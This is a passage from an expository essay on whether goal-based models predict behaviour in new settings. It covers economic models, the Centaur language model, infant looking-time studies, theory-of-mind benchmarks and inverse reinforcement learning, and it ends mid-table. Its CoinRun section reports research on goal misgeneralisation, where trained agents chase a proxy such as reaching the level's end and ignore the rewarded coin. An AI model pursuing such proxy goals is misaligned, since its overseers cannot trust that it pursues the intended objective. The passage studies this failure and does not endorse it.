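Petra Todd and Kenneth Wolpin (2006), in *Assessing the Impact of a School Subsidy Program in Mexico*, asked whether an economist could have predicted the result from families who were not receiving the subsidy. In their model, parents decide each year whether to have another child, and whether each child will go to school, work or stay at home. Nobody had paid these families for attendance, but sending a child to school meant giving up the wage the child could have earned. Wages varied, so Todd and Wolpin could infer from the families' choices how much money it took to change a decision. A subsidy of 200 pesos makes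 school cheaper relative to work, just as a wage 200 pesos lower would, although the subsidy also leaves the family richer.

The model's predictions were close to the effects that the experiment had measured. Todd and Wolpin then used the model to predict the effects of payments that the government had never tried. They estimated that the existing subsidy would raise completed schooling by about half a year, and that moving money from the early grades, which nearly all children attended anyway, to the later ones would raise it more at a similar cost.

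Neither success proves much by itself. Todd and Wolpin wrote after the Mexican experiment had finished, so they were setting aside results that were already known, whereas McFadden's survey came before the event. The subsidy was also a favourable case because it adds a known amount to the payoff for one action, and Kalouptsidi and colleagues showed that past choices can be enough to work out the response to that kind of change. Readers also cannot tell how many failed forecasts went unpublished.

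### Forty-four groups of people valuing lotteries

A fairer test would move many models between many settings and count all the results. In *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2025) did this with data from 14 papers in experimental economics. The data cover 44 groups of subjects, 30 of them from one study of 30 countries, and each group gave between 72 and 8,906 answers. The experimenters showed people lotteries with two possible prizes and asked what guaranteed sum they would value as much as each lottery. Economists call this sum the *certainty equivalent*.

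Andrews and colleagues define a *transfer error* as any measure that depends on the data used to fit a model and on data from a new setting. In the simplest version, the researcher fits a model f to one group and averages its errors on another:

transfer error = (1/m) · Σ loss(f(x), y)

Here x is a lottery, y is the certainty equivalent that a person in the second group reported, and the sum runs over all m answers from that group. With squared errors, the square root of the average is in dollars. A model fitted to any of the 44 groups can be tested on each of the other 43, which makes 1,892 pairs.

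They compared two economic theories with two general-purpose algorithms. *Expected utility* theory, in the version they used, has one parameter, which determines how quickly extra money loses its value to a person. *Cumulative prospect theory* has four, and accounts for people treating losses differently from gains and misjudging probabilities. Both are goal models, since they combine a value for money with a rule for turning that value into answers. A *random forest* averages the predictions of many trees, each of which sorts lotteries into bins with a series of yes-or-no questions and predicts a constant for each bin. *Kernel regression* bases its predictions on the answers people gave to similar lotteries.

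The second column of the table shows errors on held-out answers from the same group, relative to the random forest. The third shows the error in a new group. The last compares that error with the error the same model would make if fitted directly to the new group.

| Model | Error within a group | Error in a new group, dollars | Error in a new group, relative to refitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 1.21 | 2.56 to 16.41 | 1.00 to 1.30 |
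| Prospect theory | 1.06 | 2.46 to 15.99 | 1.00 to 1.82 |
| Random forest | 1.00 | 2.71 to 31.39 | 1.02 to 6.42 |
| Kernel regression | About 1 | 2.75 to 33.62 | 1.01 to 5.29 |

Within a group, each algorithm beat both theories in 38 cases out of 44, though not by much. In new groups, the theories did better. The ranges run from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the 1,892 pairs. If a new group comes from the same population of studies as the other 44, the probability that the error falls inside the range is at least

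(2 × 0.95 − 1) × (44 − 1)/(44 + 1) = 86%

The lower end of the range is similar for all four models, but the algorithms' range is about twice as wide because their worst errors are about twice as large. The random forest was more accurate than prospect theory in about 35% of pairs, but rarely by much. In the other pairs, its error was up to 32.8 times as large as prospect theory's. Expected utility fit worst within a group but lost the least accuracy relative to refitting.

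Andrews and colleagues also chose the algorithms' settings by cross-validation, the standard method, which picks the settings that best predict held-out data from the first group. The algorithms then transferred worse than they did with their default settings.

### New people or new lotteries?

Excess flexibility doesn't seem to be the main reason the algorithms predict badly in new settings. A model that is too flexible learns quirks of one group that other groups don't share. Andrews and colleagues tested this explanation with the 30-country study, in which 29 of the groups had valued the same 28 lotteries. If flexibility were the main problem, the random forest should have done badly here too, but its dollar errors were indistinguishable from those of the theories. An algorithm can memorise people's answers about each lottery, and answers from Peru are a reasonable guide to answers from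 Poland.

They then tested the models across lotteries. Using the 24 lotteries that all 30 groups had valued, they fitted each model to the answers about one lottery and had it predict the answers about another. The theories predicted better, by a wider margin than in the original comparison. They still predicted better when each model was fitted to three or five lotteries.

An example from Andrews and colleagues shows why. Suppose people value an even chance of $10 or nothing at $3. Expected utility and a decision tree can both fit this one answer perfectly. If another group values the same lottery at $4, both models predict $3 and are wrong by $1. But suppose people are offered a different lottery, with a 10% chance of $20 and a 90% chance of $10, and value it at $11. Expected utility predicts just under $11, while the tree still predicts $3, which is less than the smallest prize.

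The original data contained less extreme cases of the same problem. In three of the groups, every lottery had the same two prizes and only the probabilities varied. When the models were trained on one of these groups, the random forest's error averaged about 5.5 times that of prospect theory, compared with about 1.4 times when they were trained on one of the other groups.

The theories did better when the situations differed from those in the training data, and had little or no advantage when only the people differed. We would expect this pattern if goal models are mainly useful in situations where nobody has yet observed the agent. Prospect theory can fit almost any pattern of answers to two-prize lotteries, so its success doesn't come from being too rigid to fit quirks.

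However, the comparison doesn't show that a model needs to represent a goal to transfer well. For example, a simple rule could predict that people value a lottery at its lowest prize plus 60% of the difference between its average payout and that prize. This gives $3 for the first lottery and $10.60 for the new one, almost as accurate as expected utility. The rule maps lotteries to answers without describing what money is worth to anyone. Like expected utility, though, it relates one lottery to another in a sensible way, which the tree doesn't. A theory of preferences is one source of such structure, and the experiment tested it only against algorithms that had none.

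Liang, one of the economists who ran the lottery study, reviews the wider evidence in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025). She says more work is needed to establish how broadly the study's result applies, and cites one similar finding. Gechter and colleagues (2019) studied payments to families like those Mexico introduced, and found that models based on economic theory gave better recommendations for new places than black-box algorithms did.

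### When the theory fails to transfer

Theories of preferences also fail in new situations, sometimes after years of success in familiar ones. Liang describes an example from her work with Fudenberg on simple games. The Level-1 model assumes that each player expects the opponent to move at random and chooses the best reply. It predicted play in the existing laboratory games very well. Fudenberg and Liang then trained an algorithm to spot games in which the model was likely to fail, generated new games of that kind, and collected data on how people played them. The model predicted play in these new games poorly. Researchers may have happened to choose laboratory games that suited the model.

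Fudenberg and Liang also looked at games in which another algorithm had predicted people's moves correctly and the theory had not. The players behaved as though they disliked risk, which the Level-1 model ignores. With risk aversion added, the theory matched the algorithms on the existing data and also predicted well in new games, including some that other researchers had designed. The original theory was wrong about what players wanted, and tests on familiar games had not revealed the error.

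The assumed link between preferences and choices can also fail to transfer. Tobias Thomas and colleagues (2024), in *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making*, compared laboratory data on choices between gambles with choices13k, a much larger dataset collected online. Models trained on one dataset predicted the other poorly. The online participants split more evenly between the options, even when one gamble was clearly better. Thomas and colleagues suspected that these participants chose more noisily. When they added a model of the noise to a network trained on the laboratory data, the combined model predicted the online choices better than anything except models trained on those choices.

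In the softmax rule, this corresponds to a lower β. A goal model that took its β from the laboratory would therefore mispredict the online participants' choices even if it had their preferences exactly right. The bigger dataset did not solve this problem, since models trained on it were no better at predicting behaviour in the laboratory.

### Ten million choices

The algorithms in the lottery study learned from answers to one type of question, usually from a single group. A model trained on much more human behaviour might not need a theory. The strongest evidence for this comes from Centaur, a language model presented in July 2025. Its developers took an existing language model, Llama 3.1 70B, and trained it further on more than ten million choices from 160 psychology experiments, all written out in ordinary English. Centaur takes as input the experiment's instructions and a record of what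 a participant has done so far, and assigns a probability to each possible next choice.

The developers first tested Centaur on participants whose data they had held back from training. Its average log loss was 0.44, compared with 0.56 for the cognitive models that psychologists had built for the individual experiments, and 0.58 for Llama without the extra training. Centaur therefore typically gave the participant's actual choice a probability of about 64%, and the cognitive models about 57%. Many of these cognitive models include some account of what participants are trying to achieve, so the behaviour predictor predicted choices better than models that consider goals, though only in experiments it had been trained on.

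Centaur's developers then tested it on a familiar task with a new cover story, a task with three options where similar tasks in its training had offered two, and logical reasoning questions, which its training had not covered. Centaur still predicted people's choices well, and did better than the original Llama each time.

*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues, 2026) describes the test with the new cover story. In the original version, a participant chooses one of two rockets. Each usually flies to its own planet but sometimes goes to the other one. On the planet, she chooses one of two aliens, who may give her treasure. The chances of treasure slowly change, so she has to keep learning. In the new version, she travels by magic carpet, but the probabilities work the same way. Centaur scored 0.51, the cognitive model 0.61 and Llama 0.63, where lower is better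 and a coin toss would score 0.693.

The developers had fitted the cognitive model to the rocket version and kept the same parameters for the carpets, so neither model was fitted to the new story. Da Pelo and colleagues report a score of about 0.59 for a version of the cognitive model fitted to other people doing this type of task. If the two scores are comparable, the change of story barely worsened the cognitive model's predictions, and Centaur would have predicted better even without the change. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* that such comparisons put cognitive models at a disadvantage, because psychologists normally fit them to each participant separately, whereas here one set of parameters was used for everybody.

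These results are harder to dismiss than an ordinary held-out score. But when Centaur predicts a participant's fiftieth choice between magic carpets, its input includes her first 49 choices, whereas McFadden had to predict how people would choose before anyone had taken the train. A forecast of how families will respond to a new subsidy must also be made before anyone has responded. To compare Centaur with these forecasts, one would have to withhold the participants' choices and have it generate the behaviour by itself.

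### Prediction and simulation

Namazova and colleagues gave Centaur the instructions for an experiment and let it make every choice, adding each choice and its result to the record as it went.

A simple rule shows why this can give a very different result. Suppose a participant chooses the left-hand option for 55 rounds, notices that it has stopped paying, and chooses the right-hand one for the remaining 45. The rule "same as last time" correctly predicts 98 of the 99 choices after the first, because it is given the participant's previous choice each time and so misses only the switch. If the rule has to use its own previous choices instead, it starts with left and never switches, because it doesn't take payments into account.

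One of the experiments was much like this. For 50 rounds, the first option paid 80% of the time and the second 20%, and then the probabilities swapped. Centaur predicted a simulated learner's choices better than Llama did. But when Centaur played by itself, it adapted only weakly to the swap, and in some runs it kept choosing the first option. Llama changed its choices more like the simulated learner did.

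In the second experiment, people choose between two options either once or six times. They tend to explore more when they have more choices left, since they can use what they learn. Centaur predicted their choices about as well as a model built for the task, but its own choices showed little sign of this pattern. In its developers' simulations, however, Centaur had explored much as people do. Its simulated choices in the rocket task had also reproduced the mixture of strategies that people use, so the results appear to depend on the task and on how the researchers measure similarity.

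The third experiment was the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which was not in Centaur's training data. Participants sort cards by colour, shape or number, and have to work out from feedback when the rule has changed. A model built for the test beat Centaur at both prediction and simulation, and Centaur made many more errors than people do. Broad training was therefore no substitute for a model of this particular task. But Namazova and colleagues fitted their specialised models to data, so the result doesn't show that a theory brought in from a different task would have beaten Centaur.

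### How much does Centaur read?

Someone using Centaur to forecast the effect of a new policy would describe the policy in the instructions. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested how much the instructions matter on the four tasks where Centaur had done best. They removed the instructions, replaced them with an order to always answer J, or removed everything except the participant's past choices.

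Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the cognitive models on all four tasks without the instructions or with the misleading ones. Given only a list of past choices, it beat them on two of the tasks. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies on statistical patterns, such as a tendency to repeat or alternate responses, and doesn't truly understand the instructions.

The evidence from the misleading instructions is weaker than it looks, because the record still showed a participant pressing various keys, and a sensible observer would conclude that this person was ignoring the order to press J. Centaur also did significantly better with the original text than with any of the altered versions, as Liu and Ding acknowledge, so it does use some of the information in that text. The list of bare choices provides stronger evidence. If past choices alone are enough to beat a cognitive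 model, then part of Centaur's advantage comes from regularities in how people press keys, which would not help predict whether they will take a new train.

Da Pelo and colleagues argue instead that even a perfect match with people's choices wouldn't show that Centaur makes those choices the way people do, because very different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. They also tried to show that Centaur's match is easy to achieve. They told five general-purpose language models how rewards worked in the rocket task, without training them on psychology experiments, and got scores between 0.54 and 0.58, not far from Centaur's 0.51.

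That comparison has a serious weakness, because Da Pelo and colleagues included the current round's reward in the information they gave the models. When they removed it, the two models they retested scored 0.669 and 0.688, close to a coin toss. A forecaster wouldn't normally know the reward before the choice, so these models have not matched Centaur on equal terms. Da Pelo and colleagues also had to estimate the probabilities by asking each model the same question 150 times, and they describe the comparison with Centaur's scores as approximate.

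Their broader argument matters less to a forecaster than to a psychologist. If Centaur could reliably predict the effect of a school subsidy, the Mexican government could use it without knowing whether it reasons like a parent. But the government would need to know whether predictions made before any family has responded are accurate, and none of these tests provides that evidence for a real policy.

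### Can broad training replace a theory?

Broad training may work simply because it leaves fewer new situations. The lottery study gives some support for this. When Andrews and colleagues trained the models on three groups at a time, the range of the random forest's errors narrowed considerably, and its disadvantage shrank but didn't disappear. How much variety an algorithm needs depends on how the settings differ. One group may be enough if every group values the same lottery, but if each group values a single lottery drawn at random, the algorithm may need about as many groups as it would ordinarily need individual answers.

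By this account, the magic-carpet task was not very new to Centaur, which had already been trained on the same problem with rockets and only needed to recognise it. The three-option task differs more from the training data, and the logic questions differ even more. A network trained on 160 experiments may have learned something about what people want, because that is an efficient way to predict so many different choices. In that case, broad training would have produced a kind of goal model that nobody designed. We can't tell from the scores, since a network that had learned only a large number of habits might do equally well on the same tests.

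Some hybrid models keep the structure of a theory and use a network to fill in the parts that the theory leaves open. Liang gives the example of Peterson and colleagues (2021), who studied choices between gambles. In prospect theory, people add up the value of each prize, weighted by how likely it seems to them, but the theory doesn't specify exactly how value rises with money or how people misjudge probabilities. Economists usually pick a formula for each. Peterson and colleagues instead had a network learn both curves from the data and kept the rest of the theory, which predicted held-out choices better than the usual formulas did. The network could still learn curves that are wrong outside the range of the data, so the improvement doesn't guarantee better predictions for new kinds of gamble.

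Another hybrid, described in *Teaching Economics to the Machines* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), is a network trained first on artificial data generated by an economic model and then on real data. The network starts with the theory's predictions for situations that the real data may not cover, and can depart from them where the real data contradict them. Chen and colleagues tested the method on the prices of options, which are contracts that give the right to buy or sell an asset at a fixed price. It substantially outperformed both the theory alone and networks trained only on real data. The gains were largest when real data were scarce, when markets were unstable, and when the theory was only slightly wrong.

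## Can moving the target tell a goal from a habit?

McFadden had to wait for a railway to open before he could check his forecast, but an experimenter who controls the agent's surroundings can choose the change herself. The simplest test is to take two explanations that have so far predicted the same behaviour, make a change for which they predict different behaviour, and watch what the agent does. The technician accidentally ran this test by swapping the drinks in the office machine.

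Suppose a woman sits at a table with a ball on her left and a teddy bear on her right, and she takes the ball every time she reaches. She may want the ball, or she may reach left out of habit. If the left-hand spot is slightly closer, she may be taking whichever toy is nearer.

| Change | She wants the ball | She reaches left | She takes the nearer toy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Left | Left | Left |
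| New tablecloth | Left | Left | Left |
| Swap the toys | Right | Left | Left |
| Push the bear closer than the ball | Left | Left | Right |

If she reaches right after the swap, only the first explanation fits. If she reaches left, the other two both still fit, and the experimenter has to move the bear closer to tell them apart. A test with two possible outcomes splits the explanations into at most two groups. This means k tests can distinguish at most 2^k explanations, so distinguishing ten takes at least four tests.

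The whole procedure has five steps:

1. List the explanations that fit the behaviour so far.
2. Work out what each one predicts under each change you could make.
3. Choose a change on which they disagree, and alter as little else as possible.
4. Check that the agent knows about the change and can still do what each explanation predicts.
5. Make another change on which the explanations agree, to see how the agent reacts to novelty alone.

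If the woman hasn't noticed the swap, or can't reach the right-hand side of the table, she will reach left even though she wants the ball. If any change startles her into reaching right, she will seem to want the ball when she doesn't. The new tablecloth would reveal this startle response, because all three explanations predict she will keep reaching left.

### Babies watching a hand

In 1998 the psychologist Amanda Woodward used a swap to find out which explanation babies adopt when they watch someone reach. Babies can't say what they expect, but they tend to look longer at an outcome they did not expect, as Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues (2021) explain in *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)*.

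*Infants' Understanding of Object-Directed Action* describes Woodward's procedure. A hand reached out, grasped one of two toys and stayed there until the end of the trial. It repeated this until the baby's looking time had fallen to a set level, which psychologists call habituation. Woodward then swapped the toys. In each test, the hand took either the old toy in its new place or the other toy in the old place. Nine-month-olds looked longer when the hand took the other toy, even though the arm followed its familiar path. Five-month-olds did the same, but less strongly. Three-month-olds, who can't yet pick things up without help, look equally at both events in this type of test.

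When Woodward replaced the arm with a lifeless object of about the same size that touched the toy, nine-month-olds no longer showed the pattern. Six-month-olds showed it for a hand but not for a lifeless object whose fingers closed on the toy. But Gandhi and colleagues cite later studies in which babies attributed preferences even to a box that seemed to move by itself.

Gergely, Nadasdy and colleagues (1993), in *Taking the Intentional Stance at 12 Months of Age*, set a stricter standard. They argued that to show a baby attributes a goal to an agent, researchers must show that the baby expects the agent to take the most sensible route to that goal in a new situation. In their experiment, published in 1995, 12-month-olds repeatedly saw a small circle jump over an obstacle to reach a big circle. After the experimenters removed the obstacle, the small circle either jumped as before or went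 straight across, and the jump surprised the babies.

Woodward's test distinguishes wanting a toy from reaching for a place. Removing the obstacle also tests the assumed link between goals and actions, because a baby could know where the small circle was going and still expect it to jump. Babies who had first watched the circle take the same roundabout path with nothing in its way had no particular expectation when tested.

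### Do babies just look at whatever is new?

Infants may look longer for reasons that have nothing to do with goals. After Woodward's swap, the arm either makes a new movement to the old toy or repeats the old movement to the other toy, so each event contains something new. *Actions Seen through Babies' Eyes* found that nine-month-olds watching an agent act on one of two objects spent most of the familiar trials looking at that object. The other object was therefore relatively new to them, and they might have looked at it longer for that reason alone when the agent went to it.

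Woodward's tests with lifeless objects partly answer this objection. In those tests, the object also moved to one toy repeatedly, leaving the other less familiar, but the babies did not look longer when the object switched to the less familiar toy. This answer would fail if a hand draws more attention to a toy than a lifeless object does.

In the experiment with the obstacle, babies may have looked longer at the jump because it was familiar, whereas the straight path was new. The experiment therefore seems to avoid only the problem of babies preferring what is new. Bogartz, Shinskey and Schilling (2000) showed 52 babies a rotating screen three or seven times before testing them, and those who had seen it fewer times were more likely to prefer the familiar movement. The researchers concluded that the babies' looking times were explained by novelty and familiarity, not by whether an event was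 physically possible.

A liking for familiar movements should also have affected the babies who had seen the same jump with nothing in the way, but it didn't. The comparison between groups is therefore stronger evidence than the longer looking by itself.

Researchers can also track where a baby looks before the hand arrives. *Infants’ Understanding of Object-Directed Action* reports that babies in Woodward's procedure look ahead to the toy the hand will take. However, *Actions Seen through Babies’ Eyes* found that looking times and predictive gaze can support different conclusions, so tracking gaze hasn't settled the question.

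### A network that predicts other agents

*Machine Theory of Mind* (Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues, 2018) describes ToMnet, a neural network built at DeepMind to predict what other agents would do. One part of the network summarises how an agent behaved in past episodes, a second summarises what it has done so far in the current one, and a third uses both summaries to predict its next move. The researchers did not build in the assumption that agents have reward functions, so the network had to learn whatever helped it to predict.

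The agents lived in small grid worlds with walls and coloured objects. For one experiment, Rabinowitz and colleagues trained 120 of them, using ten random starting points for each combination of three agent types and four preferred objects. One type was blind, one could see nearby squares but had no memory, and one had both sight and memory. ToMnet learned from these agents and was then tested on predicting another 120, which differed only in their random starting points.

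The network was good at inferring each new agent's type from a few episodes. It even separated the agents without memory into those that followed walls clockwise and those that followed them anticlockwise, a difference its developers had not known about. But the new agents came from the same design as the old ones, so this was only a held-out test. In a simpler experiment, Rabinowitz and colleagues trained the network on one population of random agents and tested it on others, and it predicted the training population better.

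In one experiment, the objects had a 10% chance of changing places when an agent reached a halfway point. An agent that couldn't see the swap kept heading for the target's old location at first, although its goal was still the same object. Rabinowitz and colleagues report that ToMnet passed a test based on such cases. But swaps were a normal part of ToMnet's training data, so the test provides little evidence of how it would handle an unfamiliar change.

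### Testing machines like babies

Gandhi and colleagues designed the Baby Intuitions Benchmark to test predictions in unfamiliar situations. Each episode shows eight familiar trials, then a changed one with either an expected or an unexpected ending. In the preference task, a shape moves eight times to the same one of two objects, which is always in roughly the same place. Then the objects swap places. In the unexpected ending, the shape goes to the other object, which is now roughly where the first one was. This ending looks more like the familiar trials, so a model that only compares pictures will wrongly pick it as the expected one.

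The 28,000 training episodes cover the necessary skills separately. In some, a shape crosses the grid to a single object. In others, a shape consistently chooses one of two objects right beside it. To pass the preference task, a model has to combine these skills.

Gandhi and colleagues tested three neural networks based on ToMnet. Two cloned the shape's actions, and the third predicted the next frame of the video. A network passed if its worst prediction error was larger for the unexpected ending than for the expected one, so guessing would score 50%. Zhi-Xuan, Gothoskar and colleagues later tested a goal model on the same tasks in *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2022).

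| What the model has to expect | Cloning, simple network | Cloning, recurrent network | Video network | Bayesian goal model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent follows its preferred object to a new place | 26.3% | 48.3% | 47.6% | 99.7% |
| A new agent need not share the old one's preference | 48.7% | 48.2% | 50.3% | 99.2% |
| The agent may take the other object if its favourite is walled off | 76.9% | 81.6% | 74.0% | 99.7% |
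| The agent stops making a detour once it is pointless | 94.0% | 92.8% | 99.2% | 94.9% |
| An agent that always made pointless detours may keep doing so | 73.8% | 56.5% | 50.1% | 96.6% |
| The agent fetches a key only if a barrier blocks its way | 47.1% | 56.8% | 62.9% | 99.7% |

The score of 26.3% is more informative than the scores near 50% because the simple network had learned that agents prefer places, so it usually predicted the wrong ending after the swap. In about 70% of trials, the other two networks predicted that the shape would go to the nearer object, regardless of which object it had chosen before. All three networks had done well on held-out episodes of the training tasks.

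The networks were also good at predicting short paths, and the video network did this better than the goal model. But a rule such as "take the shortest path to an object" is enough for that task. The networks with memory for sequences mostly applied this rule even to agents that had made pointless detours in all eight familiar trials.

### How the Bayesian model uses eight trials

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues assume that each agent has a preference among objects and a level of efficiency, which is the β of the softmax rule. The model starts with a prior for both and updates them after every trial. Suppose it initially treats all preferences between a blue and a red object as equally likely, and then sees an agent go to the blue one eight times out of eight. It predicts blue on the ninth trial with probability

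(8 + 1) / (8 + 2) = 90%

If a different agent appears, the prediction goes back to 50%. If a wall surrounds the blue object, the model excludes that object and predicts red.

One measure of surprise is how far the model's beliefs about the agent's goal shift during the trial. If the familiar agent goes to blue, the probability that blue is its goal rises from 0.9 to nearly 1, a shift of about 0.1. If it goes to red, the shift is about 0.9. For a new agent, the shift is about 0.5 either way. The model measures surprise about the agent's efficiency in the same way, so after eight pointless detours, a ninth is unsurprising. A third measure covers movements that the model can't explain well. The model converts each measure into a plausibility score between 0 and 1 and multiplies the three scores, so one big surprise is enough to make the trial implausible.

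The comparison with the networks was uneven. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues gave their model the rules of the grid world and the exact position of everything in it. More importantly, they built in the assumption that goals are objects. The model couldn't make the simple network's mistake, because its possible explanations didn't include a preference for a place. If a shape preferred one corner of the grid, whatever was there, the goal model would be wrong and the simple network would probably be right.

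### Leaving out one kind of change at a time

Shu, Bhandwaldar and colleagues (2021) made a related benchmark, *AGENT*, from 3D animations. Some of its trials are based on Woodward's swap and the removed obstacle. Others hide part of the scene, so that the observer has to infer an obstacle from an agent's detour. Still others show how much effort an agent will make for each of two objects, then let it choose between them. About 91% of the time, individual people correctly judged which of two endings was more surprising.

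Shu and colleagues compared an extended version of ToMnet with a Bayesian planner called BIPaCK, which infers an agent's rewards and costs by simulating its possible routes in a physics engine. They trained both models on all kinds of trial, then again with some kinds left out.

| Model | Trained on every kind of trial | Tested on a trial type left out of training | Tested on a whole scenario left out |
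|---|---|---|---|
| Extended ToMnet | 90% | 65% | 71% |
| BIPaCK | 96% | 94% | 94% |

With full training, the network was almost as accurate as a person, but part of its success came from a shortcut. In some of the preference trials, the agent always avoided the object behind the harder obstacle, so the network could predict the choice without inferring the agent's preference. It scored 100% on these trials but only 57% and 67% on the other two types. In one test, a trial type was left out of training, and the network was never trained on animations of an agent passing through a solid wall. It rated this as less surprising than the sensible route 95% of the time.

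BIPaCK's worst results came from trials with a low wall. It sometimes predicted that the agent would walk round the wall when the agent actually jumped over it, because the planner's estimate of the effort of jumping was wrong. Having the right goal did not prevent this error. Like the model of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, BIPaCK assumes that goals are objects, and it also had accurate 3D positions. Its advantage over the network may therefore come as much from modelling how walls affect movement as from inferring goals.

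Researchers are still studying the limits of networks like ToMnet. A paper in *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) presents another such network, ToMnet-N, as a case study of what the approach can't do.

### The coin at the end of the level

When the agent is a trained program, experimenters can watch what it does after a change and don't need to measure anyone's surprise. The best-known example uses CoinRun, a simple video game introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). A character starts at the far left of a level, avoids obstacles and monsters, and collects a coin at the far right. The coin is the only reward. A program generates as many levels as the developers need, so they can test an agent on levels it has never played.

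If the coin is always at the right-hand end, an agent whose goal is to get the coin and an agent whose goal is to reach that end will behave the same way, however much the levels vary. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) separated the two goals by moving the coin to random places that the agent could reach. The trained agents generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

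Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralisation*, meaning that an agent keeps its skills in changed conditions but uses them to pursue something other than the reward it was trained on. They separately counted agents that died or got stuck, since those failures would not be evidence about goals. Because a character running through a level will sometimes bump into a coin by accident, they also calculated how often it would have hit an invisible one.

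The agents missed the coin slightly less often than this calculation implied, but this may not reflect even a weak interest in coins. The standard agent in a later paper, *CoinRun* (2023), also did better than expected, by 3.63%, possibly just because it had learned to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck.

Langosco and colleagues then trained new agents with the coin in a random place in a small share of levels. Moving the coin in just 2% of levels made the agents go for it much more often, and larger shares helped more. The average training score would barely have revealed the original problem. With the coin moved in 2% of levels, an agent that collected every coin at the end of a level and missed every coin elsewhere would lose only 2% of its score.

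*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that agents trained with the coin at random points in the last fifth of the level also collected it when it appeared anywhere else. Agents needed more variation in another game, where Langosco and colleagues trained them to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze. These agents ran to the corner when the cheese was elsewhere. Placing the cheese across a larger region in training helped, but the agents still partly relied on location until the region was quite large.

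As a different remedy, *CoinRun*'s developers let their agent keep learning in levels with moved coins, but without telling it when it had earned a reward. They report that it learned to go for the coin. However, they were testing their own method. The agent also had experience of the changed levels, so it faced an easier test than the agents that met a moved coin for the first time.

### The explanations nobody listed

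If an agent runs past the coin, its goal may be to reach the wall at the end of the level or just to move right. Moving the coin can't distinguish these two goals, so Langosco and colleagues built levels in which the character could pass through the wall. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept going right. If the cases were independent, we can be 95% confident that it would stop at the wall less than 2.6% of the time.

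The trained system's *critic* pointed to a different goal. The critic estimates future reward and, during training, guides the part of the system that chooses actions. Its estimates were highest when the character was next to the wall. In a test with 950 images, showing a coin made no discernible difference to them. An experimenter who inferred the agent's goal from the critic would have predicted that the agent would stop at the wall.

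Even when an agent follows an object, we may not know how broadly to describe the agent's goal. Spaepen and Spelke (2007) ask in *Will any doll do?* whether 12-month-olds think that a person reaching for an orange dump truck wants that particular truck, any orange dump truck, or something from a broader category. All three explanations predict that the person will still reach for the truck after it swaps places with a doll. An experimenter could distinguish between them by offering a second orange truck, or a blue one.

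The same problem arose when Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to go to a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89% of the time, so colour mattered more than shape. But the test didn't include a yellow wall, so it can't show whether the agent would prefer a yellow gem to a yellow wall.

Beliefs can also look like goals. In another game used by Langosco and colleagues, agents earned a reward for opening chests, each of which used up a key. There were twice as many chests as keys in training. When the researchers reversed that ratio, the agents still went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Langosco and colleagues conclude that the agents had learned to treat collecting keys as a goal. But an agent whose only goal was to open chests might also hoard keys if it still expected them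 to be scarce. Some agents also tried to collect the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen that showed how many they already had, which is easier to explain if collecting keys was a goal.

The agent may also have no goal at all. A program that always runs right and jumps when something is in its way would pass for an agent that wants to go right. Langosco and colleagues propose comparing two probabilities for the path τ that the agent took:

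p_agent(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) · η(R)

p_device(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) · η(d)

The first averages over possible reward functions R, weighted by their prior probabilities η(R), and assumes the agent pursues R fairly competently. The second averages over fixed policies d, most of which serve no purpose. If the first is larger, the path looks more like the pursuit of some goal.

They tried this in a small grid world where each square was a possible goal. One policy reliably went to where its target had been in training, even though the target had moved. Its path was about 8 million times as probable under the first formula as under the second. Another policy had memorised a single route and moved at random when it started somewhere else. Its path was about 14 times as probable under the second formula as under the first.

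This calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger worlds, as Langosco and colleagues acknowledge, and somebody still has to list the possible goals. An easier test is to put the target where a simple reflex would not reach it. A program that only moved up and right would get stuck in most mazes, so the agents that reached the top right corner of new mazes provide better evidence of a goal than the ones that ran past the coin.

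## How is an inferred reward function tested in changed environments?

Langosco and colleagues were testing agents, so they could move the coin and observe what the agents did. An inferred reward function only assigns numbers, and it has to be turned into behaviour before it can succeed or fail. The most direct way is to train a new policy on it in a changed environment and measure how much true reward that policy earns.

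### Training a new policy on the inferred reward

The test has four steps:

1. Write a reward function and train an expert on it.
2. Record the expert's behaviour and infer a reward from the recordings, without looking at the true one.
3. Change the environment and train a new policy on the inferred reward.
4. Score the new policy by the true reward.

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ran this test on two tasks. In one, a point moves through a small maze to a goal, and has to go round the left side of a wall during training but the right side in the test. In the other, a simulated four-legged "ant" learns to run forwards, and the experimenters then shrink and disable its two front legs.

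Their method, adversarial IRL (AIRL), trains a policy to behave like the expert while a second network, the discriminator, tries to tell the two apart. The discriminator estimates the probability that a step came from the expert as

D = exp f(s, a, s′) / [exp f(s, a, s′) + π(a | s)]

Here π is the policy in training and f is a function that the discriminator learns. Once the policy matches the expert, the discriminator's best output is D = ½, so f must equal the logarithm of π(a | s). If we used f as the reward, actions the expert took more often would earn more. This reward would only predict the expert's behaviour, and maximising it in the changed maze would send the point into the wall.

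Fu and colleagues therefore split f into two parts:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γ · h(s′) − h(s)

The h terms have the form of potential shaping, so they can absorb any shaping in f. After training, the experimenters discard h and keep g, which depends only on the state. The table shows the mean true reward that Fu and colleagues report over five runs. GAIL is an imitation method that also uses a discriminator but keeps only the policy, and GAN-GCL is an earlier IRL method that evaluates whole trajectories.

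| Policy in the changed environment | Maze | Ant |
|---|---|---|
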